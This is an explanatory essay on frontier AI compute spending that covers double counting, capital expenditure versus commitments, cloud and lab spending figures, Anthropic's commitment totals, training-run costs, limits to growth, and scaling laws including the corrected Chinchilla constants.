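# Compute spending on frontier AI: how much of it research, customers and competition explain

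## What developers buy, and what it means to say that something drives the spending

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to build and run AI models. People measure it in arithmetic operations, chips or dollars. It comes from thousands of specialised processors working together in data centres. Compute is the largest expense for leading AI companies. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading companies for which a breakdown exists.

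Frontier developers train models at or near the highest capability of the day. In the United States these are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI), and China has several more. Four "cloud giants", Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, own most of the large data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use.

Together these companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres, and observers explain the spending in three ways. Some say that developers need more and larger experiments to build better models. Others point to commercial demand, from customers who want the product and investors who want growth. Others say that developers are racing, meaning that each spends more, or moves faster, than it would choose to if its rivals held back. The explanation matters for AI safety because the remedies differ. An agreement among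 developers to slow down could cut spending that comes from racing, but might do little about capacity that customers are waiting to pay for.

### One dollar, counted several times

Suppose a business pays $100 to Cursor, which sells a coding application built on other companies' models. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* cites an estimate from the research group Exponential View that Cursor pays roughly $60 of this to Anthropic or OpenAI, which then pays roughly $30 to a cloud company for compute. The three companies book revenue of $100, $60 and $30. Adding these gives $190 of "AI revenue", although the customer spent only $100. The safe method is to add what each company keeps after paying its supplier: $40, $30 and $30.

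The same thing happens further down the supply chain, when the cloud company buys its equipment. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a data centre owner pays a server maker $50,000 for each chip, already mounted in a server. The server maker paid $40,000 for that chip to Nvidia, the leading chip designer, and Nvidia paid $10,000 to contractors such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make it. The three payments add up to $100,000, although the data centre owner spent only $50,000.

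Power suppliers get a smaller share of the spending. The analyst Rasgon estimated in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* that a site drawing one gigawatt (about the output of a large nuclear reactor) uses $1.3 billion of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. With the inputs from Epoch AI's cost model, a price of 8.34 cents and equipment running at 71% of capacity, the bill is closer to $0.6 billion. Both figures are small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that the chips and buildings cost.

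An investor's money follows the same route, but it can return to the investor. Microsoft paid for part of its roughly $13 billion stake in OpenAI with credits for Azure, its own cloud service, and OpenAI spends those credits on Azure, according to Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, an investor's account of the industry. The investment and the cloud revenue are then largely the same money. Catalyst regards this as neither fraudulent nor unusual, and suggests counting only money from outside, meaning payments by the people who use AI and capital from investors who are not also suppliers. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all suppliers, investors, customers and competitors of Anthropic. If Google builds a data centre and rents it to Anthropic, the data centre is Google's investment even though a competitor uses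 it.

Economists who study the whole economy face a related problem, and the correction can be large. Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs analysts started with a $400 billion rise since 2022 in American firms' spending on AI infrastructure. After they removed price inflation, foreign sales and imported inputs, about $160 billion of American output remained. The problem is simpler to fix for the companies themselves, by measuring spending at the same stage of the chain throughout.

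### What the chips do

Training is how a model learns from data. The final training run, which produces a released model, comes late in a long development process. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list what else a developer pays for: experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models generate), and whole models that it never releases. Research compute means all of these plus the final runs.

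Inference means running a finished model to answer requests from paying customers, free users or the developer's own staff. When an engineer asks a model to write code for its successor, that inference serves research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, therefore propose that developers report internal inference separately from training, evaluation, experiments and service to outside users.

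Research compute is also split between capability research, which aims to make models able to do more, and safety research, which aims to make them less likely to cause harm. People dispute where the line falls because some work does both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Developers can often move the same chips between all these jobs. For example, SpaceX was training its model Grok 5 at a site called Colossus II, and in May 2026 it agreed to rent capacity there and at the neighbouring Colossus to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to a passage from its share-offering document quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic has built software that assigns work among chips of four different makes, as Forlini reported.

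Developers can switch chips between research and serving customers only within limits. Amazon notes that speed and cost per query matter far more for inference than for training, so designers now make some chips specifically for inference. A chip's age also affects how it is used. In Epoch AI's overview, the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, and older chips stay in wide use for other work. Large training runs need months of planning and reserved hardware, so a developer cannot reassign its chips from one day to the next, but it has wide freedom to do so over a year or two. An order for chips is therefore poor evidence of how the buyer will use them.

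### Capital expenditure, expense and commitment

News reports often treat three different kinds of sum as equivalent. Capital expenditure is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Compute expense is the cost of the compute a developer uses in a given year. A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease compute in future years, and it becomes an expense only as those years arrive.

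Suppose a cloud company builds a one-gigawatt data centre for $44 billion, spending $30 billion on computing equipment and $14 billion on everything else. (These are typical costs per gigawatt of server power, according to Epoch AI.) Before construction starts, a developer signs a five-year contract to rent the whole site for $12 billion a year.

| Sum | Whose money | Amount | When it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
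| Compute commitment | Developer | $60 billion | On signing |
| Capital expenditure | Cloud company | $44 billion | During construction |
| Compute expense | Developer | $12 billion a year | Each year of use |

Adding these figures would count some of the same money more than once, giving $116 billion of AI spending for one $44 billion site. The developer will pay $60 billion in rent in total, and that rent repays the cloud company for its $44 billion.

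The cloud company's own yearly cost depends on its guess about how long the equipment will last. If it expects the equipment to last five years and the rest twenty, depreciation is $6 billion a year on the equipment and $0.7 billion on the rest. Power and upkeep add $1.3 billion, bringing the total to $8 billion and leaving $4 billion of the rent for interest and profit. If the equipment lasts only three years, the yearly cost rises to $12 billion and nothing is left. Epoch AI's fuller model, which includes the cost of capital, gives a similarly wide range, from about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

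Some commitments are harder to cancel than others. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic must pay much of the money it has pledged to cloud companies regardless of how much compute it uses, while many of its own customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. By contrast, either side could end Anthropic's May agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. InterCapital, an investment firm, lists that agreement at up to $45 billion through May 2029, but the notice term meant Anthropic was obliged to pay only about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion.

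A developer's compute commitments can far exceed its current spending. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and by early November its commitments had reached about $895.4 billion, spread over roughly two decades, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Developers accept such obligations partly because short-term compute is more expensive. Anthropic told investors that compute under short-term contracts costs significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year ones, and named $5.0 billion of short-term compute as a main cause of its third-quarter loss.

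### Three meanings of "driven by"

Saying that research, customers or rivalry drives this spending can mean any of three things. It can describe the company's *stated reason* for spending, the actual *use* of the chips, or the spending's *dependence* on that factor, meaning that the spending would change without it.

A hypothetical lab called Alder spends $10 billion a year on compute, $7 billion of it on research and $3 billion on serving customers. Its chief executive sincerely says the research is for curing disease. Then Birch, its only serious rival, stops training new models, and Alder cuts its research spending to $3 billion. So $4 billion of the original $10 billion depended on competition with Birch. The chief executive's explanation didn't mention this, and Alder's accounts would not have shown it, because Alder spent all of that money on experiments.

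Unlike shares of use, shares of dependence don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose Birch had carried on, but Alder had lost its customers. Investors would have lost confidence too, and Alder's spending might have dropped by $8 billion. Or suppose larger experiments had stopped producing better models, and Alder had cut $6 billion. Together with the $4 billion cut if Birch had stopped, these effects come to $18 billion on a budget of $10 billion. The total can exceed the budget because the same dollar can depend on a rival, a paying market and a promising experiment all at once, and removing any of them removes the dollar. The question of how much of the spending rivalry explains can therefore have a good answer even if the budget can't be divided among the three causes.

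Real cases are as mixed as the invented one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to speed up its own AI research, and its prospectus as a claim that the business will lose to rivals if this fails. On that reading, the compute is used for research, and the stated reason is partly competition. Commercial pressure can also reduce research compute. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for the earlier GPT-4.5, probably because the alternative would have taken longer and OpenAI was under market pressure. This is an inference by outsiders, but it suggests that customers and research compete for time as well as chips.

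### What counts as evidence

Audited accounts are the strongest evidence of how developers use compute, because an outside firm has checked the totals, but each company still chooses its own categories. Denain and Wu point out that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, disclosed what it paid outside suppliers for research compute but did not separately report its spending on the hardware it owns. Chan and colleagues warn that developers organise their work differently, so one company's "research" may not match another's, and that outsiders would struggle to verify figures that companies collect about themselves.

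A prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, needs slightly more care because it combines audited years with newer, unaudited quarters and management's own account of the business. The company is legally liable for material misstatements, but no regulator vouches for the document. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on its accuracy or adequacy. Summaries by others need still more care. Forlini and Kahn both used the same October prospectus, but Forlini arrived at commitments of up to $567 billion and Kahn, who counted chip leases, at up to $750 billion.

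Leaked accounts vary widely in reliability. The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats it as "reported, not filed", which seems right because the numbers are probably sound but the company has not stood behind their publication. The figures for 2024 are weaker. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so the last quarter is a projection, and Epoch AI says readers should not consider them completely reliable. The documents also spread $1 billion of research compute over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, doubled the $1 billion, and reached a total of $5 billion for research and training. If it had guessed three years, the total would have been $6 billion.

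Outside estimates come next, and they fill the gaps that companies leave. To price a training run, Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A hypothetical run of 10²⁵ operations on Nvidia's H800 chips would cost about $12 million if each chip achieved 35% of its peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rented for $1.50 an hour. At 15% of peak and $3.00 an hour, it would cost about $56 million. Both pairs of assumptions are within the ranges that Denain and Wu consider reasonable, so this kind of estimate can show whether final runs are a small or a large part of a budget, but it can't answer much finer questions. Estimates for a lab inside a larger company are even less precise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind at the equivalent of 1.0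 million to 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

Executives' statements show the reasons they give for spending, but little about whether those are the real reasons, because the executives are usually also raising money, recruiting staff or talking to regulators. A statement is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when a company tells prospective shareholders that it may be unable to pay its bills.

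None of this shows what the spending depends on. The best evidence for that is whether a developer buys less compute when conditions change, such as when a rival pauses, demand falls or a safety test goes badly. Such episodes are rare, and several conditions tend to change together. Existing commitments also hide a developer's response. A developer that decides today to slow down still owes next year's rent, so its compute expense may keep rising long after the decision. The response is more likely to show in which contracts it signs or declines after the decision, and in how it uses the chips it must pay for anyway.

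## How much is being spent, and by whom

The companies that build the data centres spend the most. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the four. That could have paid for five typical one-gigawatt AI data centres, which cost $38 billion each up front according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (the $44 billion in the earlier example was per gigawatt of server power). By comparison, the data centres that OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025 had a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts.

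| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year | Guidance for all of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | about +30% | $170 billion |
| All four | over $210 billion | +84% | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's quarterly figures here are approximate because they are the total minus the other three companies' figures. Google and Amazon gave matching figures on their earnings calls. Google reported $51.4 billion for the quarter and kept its full-year range, and Amazon still expected about $220 billion.

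The columns are not strictly comparable. Amazon's guidance covers cash spending, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon also counts finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases on credit. Amazon's spending also covers more than computing. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion.

Spending has grown quickly but fairly steadily. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their guidance for 2026 is nearly three times as much, or growth of about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the same rate for the cloud companies' recent growth. Guidance for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July. In October the top of the range fell by $5 billion because Microsoft cut its forecast, which it attributed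 to outside suppliers delivering capacity late. A lower forecast therefore does not necessarily mean that a company has chosen to spend less.

The research firm TrendForce expects a larger group of nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine are the four cloud giants, the American cloud company Oracle, and four Chinese companies: ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Fitzgerald thinks the four giants alone are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the AI market slows seriously. All of these figures are forecasts, and TrendForce has already raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%.

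Capital expenditure also leaves out some construction. Meta is paying for only a fifth of two data centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, which together are expected to cost $41 billion. Other investors are putting up the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will lease the finished sites from 2028 and 2029.

### What the developers spend

Most of a developer's spending on compute is rent, so the developers' figures overlap with the ones above. Anthropic's own capital expenditure was $482 million in the first half of 2026 (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Its compute and infrastructure expense over the same six months was $8.945 billion, about 19 times as much (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).

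Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*, gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Spending for all of 2025 was about $7.3 billion, based on Sacra's revenue figure and Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), which puts compute at 160% of that year's revenue.

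Part of the latest jump reflects higher prices. Anthropic's expense rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion in the third, and $5.0 billion of that $9.9 billion was the costly short-term compute described above. Anthropic has not published how much extra it paid for short-term compute. If it cost twice as much as long-term compute, the same capacity would have cost about $7.4 billion at long-term prices, and expense would have grown 32% over the quarter instead of 76%. Epoch AI also found that the hourly price of AI chips across the market had risen by about 30% from the start of 2026 to May.

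OpenAI spends more, but its figures are less certain. Press reports put its bill for cloud compute at about $16 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from the $16 billion and plausible chip prices, and the result broadly matched its estimate from the company's power capacity. The $16 billion presumably excludes the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers.

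The Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. By that estimate, OpenAI's spending grew 2.3-fold in 2025, and it will grow a further 3.1-fold in 2026 if the company keeps to its plan. Epoch AI itself puts the growth rate at about threefold a year.

Anthropic is catching up with OpenAI in compute spending. If its fourth-quarter spending only matches its third, it will have spent about $29 billion in 2026, or 57% of OpenAI's planned $50 billion, up from about 46% in 2025.

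OpenAI's capacity has grown faster than its spending. Its power capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 the year after that. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power quadrupled each year, because newer chips do more work per watt. Spending is also totaled over the whole year, while capacity is measured in December, after most of the year's growth.

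The best public estimates for labs inside larger companies are of computing capacity. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same peak computing power. The last column compares each median with Epoch AI's main estimate of the world's working AI compute at the time, 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
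| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's $16 billion works out to about $9,200 for each H100-equivalent it had at the end of the year. Applying that rate to other companies gives crude estimates of their compute costs in 2025: about $15 billion for Google DeepMind, $9 billion for Meta and $6 billion for SpaceX. The same method gives $11 billion for Anthropic, which spent about $7.3 billion, so these estimates could easily be too high by half. Those for Google and Meta may also be too high because the two companies own most of their chips and don't pay a cloud provider's profit margin on them.

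SpaceX now rents out much of its capacity. Forlini reported that the deals it made with Anthropic between May and October 2026 are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX was also planning to expand Colossus II to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Counting all of its data centres as spending on its own models would now wrongly include a good deal of Anthropic's compute.

Spending by Chinese developers is the hardest to estimate. If TrendForce counts spending by the four big American companies the way Fitzgerald does, Oracle and the four Chinese companies will together spend between $217 billion and $237 billion in 2026. That total sets only a loose upper limit on the Chinese share. It includes far more than model development and leaves out independent developers such as Z.ai.

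Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus II, the largest AI data centre in the world. This gives some sense of the gap in hardware, but Chinese companies may have more capacity spread over smaller sites.

### Anthropic's commitments, and why the totals disagree

Between late September and mid-November 2026, news outlets published at least six different totals for what Anthropic had promised to spend on compute, ranging from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. The totals differ mostly because Anthropic left the figure blank in the prospectus it made public on October 26, as Global Data Center Hub pointed out, and reporters calculated their own from different parts of the document.

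The parts were these:

- At the end of June, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of purchase commitments, which are promises to buy at least a minimum amount of computing service.
- It had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.
- After June, new and amended agreements added about $245 billion.
- Separately, Anthropic estimated that it would use $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, between 2028 and 2031. It kept this estimate out of its table of commitments.

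Adding the first three gives $832 billion, but the categories overlap, as Global Data Center Hub warned, so this sum counts some obligations twice.

| Total | Date in 2026 | Source | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $518 billion | September 29 | Press report | An earlier draft of the prospectus |
| $542–567 billion | October 26 | Forlini | $417 billion of signed deals plus the TPU estimate |
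| $475–750 billion | October 26 | Kahn | Cloud purchases alone at the low end; chip leases added at the high end |
| $630 billion | October 27 | Tully | Seven service agreements and equipment leases |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | Anthropic's first amendment | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases not yet started |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 | Anthropic's later amendment | The same, updated |

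The first of these comes from *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Forlini dates the $417 billion of deals to December 31, 2025, but this is probably a misreading, because on that day Anthropic had only $54.6 billion in purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion in leases that had not yet started.

The two November totals are the best ones to use because they come from Anthropic itself and cover everything signed by the time of filing. They still changed within weeks. Rijo reported that the commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the seven days between the first prospectus and the first amendment.

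About half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments falls due by the end of 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, that the total reaches $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and that nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. That averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and about $30 billion a year after that. The later payments are mainly for power and buildings. Some of those agreements run for 20 years, according to Global Data Center Hub, while Anthropic's leases on Broadcom chips run for five.

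Anthropic's compute expense was about $22 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, and the $70.7 billion due over the following 12 months is more than three times that. Payments don't exactly match accounting expense, but the comparison shows that Anthropic had already contracted for most of another year of very fast growth. That growth would also be hard to reverse, since Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion in his count, or $441 billion, was non-cancellable.

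Like Anthropic, Google has made large spending commitments. At the end of September, it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases that had not started and other obligations, Fitzgerald reported. Google buys equipment partly to serve customers such as Anthropic, so both companies' totals probably include some of the same computing.

### Who uses the world's AI compute

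In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. Epoch AI called these estimates more tentative than its usual work, but its September figures lead to the same conclusion. The five medians in the table above add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million then in operation.

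The world total is the weakest part of this estimate. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but some of those were not yet installed. The figure of 16 million assumes that chips enter use three months after they are sold. If the delay was six months, only about 12 million were running, and the developers' share was 51%. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting that would raise the share by as much as 5 percentage points. The developers' share was therefore likely, but not certainly, less than half.

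The rest of the compute served other purposes. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own Gemini models. Outside analysts estimated that about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025 went to the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements. Smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and work on video, biology and robotics used some of the remainder.

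The large cloud companies' total capital expenditure is a limited guide to frontier AI development. It could rise by 84% because advertisers want better targeting or ordinary businesses are moving more work to the cloud, with no change at the frontier labs. A developer can also quadruple its compute in a year without any rise in that expenditure, by renting a larger share of existing capacity. The reasons OpenAI or Anthropic spends so much therefore do not by themselves explain the $720 billion to $740 billion.

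But that gap is closing. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. During that year, the world's stock tripled while OpenAI's quadrupled. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers that start with a combined 20% and keep growing at OpenAI's rate would reach about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Anthropic's compute bill more than tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, so the developers' share today is probably higher than the 2025 estimates.

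### The price of one training run

A final training run costs far less than these totals might suggest. Developers rarely publish the size of their largest runs, and Epoch AI has only limited data on closed models released after early 2025. Before then, the compute used in frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. That trend is not a safe guide to 2026, because OpenAI appears to have used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's.

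Outsiders can estimate the cost of a run from its size. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost between $120 million and $560 million under the formula from Denain and Wu set out earlier. The formula makes cost proportional to the number of operations, so a run of 10²⁷ would cost between $1.2 billion and $5.6 billion.

One very large site can perform about 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. At 35% of peak speed, that many operations take about 800 million chip-hours on H100-class hardware. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 330,000 chips, slightly more than the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents in all of Colossus 1.

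Under its contract with SpaceX, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus II, or $4.1 billion for 100 days. This is near the top of the calculated range, which would make sense if Anthropic is paying well above the usual rate, as Epoch AI thinks possible.

So a single run on this scale costs a few billion dollars at most. Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and even the $5.6 billion run would take up only 14% of a year's spending at that rate. Epoch AI notes that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of smaller runs, on the scale of GPT-4, at the same time.

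### How long fourfold growth could last

Worldwide capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI puts that at almost 1% of the world's economic output, or 3% of US GDP. The four cloud giants' guidance for 2026 comes to about 2.2% of US GDP. These percentages only indicate the scale of the spending, which adds much less than that to US output, as the Goldman Sachs figures showed earlier.

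Spending that quadruples every year soon becomes large even by this standard. The time it takes to reach any given ceiling is:

years = ln(ceiling ÷ current spending) ÷ ln(4)

Anthropic is spending on compute at a rate of about $40 billion a year. If that rate kept quadrupling every year, it would reach $1 trillion, about 1% of world output, by the end of 2028. That is a 25-fold increase, which would take ln(25) ÷ ln(4), or 2.3 years. Spending would reach $10 trillion in the summer of 2030 and pass the present size of the US economy, about $33 trillion, in 2031.

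The result depends very little on the choice of ceiling. If investors would put up $4 trillion a year for a single company, rather than $1 trillion, the expected slowdown in growth would come only one year later, by the end of 2029.

AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a developer can quadruple its computing power annually while its spending rises only 3.1-fold. At that rate, Anthropic's annual spending would reach $1 trillion in 2.9 years, instead of the 2.3 years it would take if spending also quadrupled. OpenAI's annual spending, starting from $50 billion in 2026 and tripling each year, would reach $1 trillion in 2.7 years.

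The supply of chips could limit growth before money does. The leading developers can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's compute, but once they use most of it, their growth depends on how fast manufacturers and builders can expand. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require total capital expenditure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to dramatically speed up economic growth.

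AI would keep improving even if spending slowed. If spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would still grow for some years because companies would add new chips faster than they retired old ones. Each chip is also getting more done. Epoch AI found that in the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

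## The case that research needs drive the spending

The people who hold this view start from the observation that models trained with more compute have been better, by an amount that researchers could predict. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), some of the company's founders noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were "consistently smarter", and guessed that the total budget for training compute might matter more than anything else. In 2019 several of them turned the guess into equations, called scaling laws. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) describes the company as one big bet on those equations. Four of its seven co-founders wrote the scaling laws paper, and they left OpenAI to start Anthropic ten months after it came out.

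The strongest version of the argument rests on four claims. First, more compute reliably produces a better model. Second, nobody can tell which methods will work at the next scale without trying them, so most of the cost is in experiments. Third, AI systems now do some of the research, which also takes compute. Fourth, researchers can study the dangers of the most capable models only in those models. If all this is right, a developer with no rivals and no customers would still want far more compute than it has. The way developers use their chips fits the argument. For example, research took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

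### What ten times more compute buys

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's errors fall along a smooth curve as its size, data and compute grow. They advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and concluded that this was wrong: size and data should grow at about the same rate. Their formula became the standard one:

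L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no one can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The constants A, a, B and b come from fitting the curve to experimental results.

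Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, reconstructed the data from Hoffmann and colleagues' graphs and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow. Margins that small would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

| Constant | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 |
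| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The correction changes the recommended model size and amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For the same compute, the published constants imply a model roughly half that size, trained on about twice the data. The corrected constants give almost exactly the model size and amount of data the team used.

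Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with ten times Chinchilla's compute can make both the model and the data 3.16 times larger. With the corrected constants, the loss changes like this:

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 + 0.157 = 1.974 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.817 + 0.104 = 1.921 |
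| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.817 + 0.069 = 1.886 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of a model's loss by about a third. The first increase raises the probability the model typically gives the correct next token from 13.9% to 14.6%. That looks like a very poor return, and each further increase costs ten times as much as the last and achieves less.

Supporters of scaling reply that small differences in loss have gone along with large differences in what models can do. They may well be right, but the formula predicts only loss. Anthropic wrote in the same 2023 essay that large models differ from small ones in kind, with "sudden, unpredictable changes". So a developer can forecast the loss of its next model quite well without knowing what the model will be able to do until after training.

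The 2023 essay also argued that spending could keep growing a lot, because training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. That gap is now much smaller. If chips reach 25% of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour each, a training run of 10²⁷ operations costs about $2.2 billion, nearly half of the collider's roughly $5 billion construction cost.

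### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

The Hoffmann formula describes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then adjust the model in post-training. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

That changed with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Most of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. This inference uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does, as Denain and Wu note, so the same number of operations costs more. The finished model also costs more to run because it produces more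 text for each answer.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new post-training techniques let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustrative example, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would produce an equally good model.

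Applying the new post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 might have produced a better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments, and perhaps the training data. Experiments on larger models are slower and more expensive because the models take longer and cost more to run through practice problems. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. On this account, which OpenAI has not confirmed, the company scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result as GPT-5 in August 2025.

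GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Some models that used more, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform the best models from other developers.

OpenAI's final run shrank, which counts against the simplest version of the research argument, that a better model always needs a bigger final run. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute nearly doubled, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is based on projections in the press.

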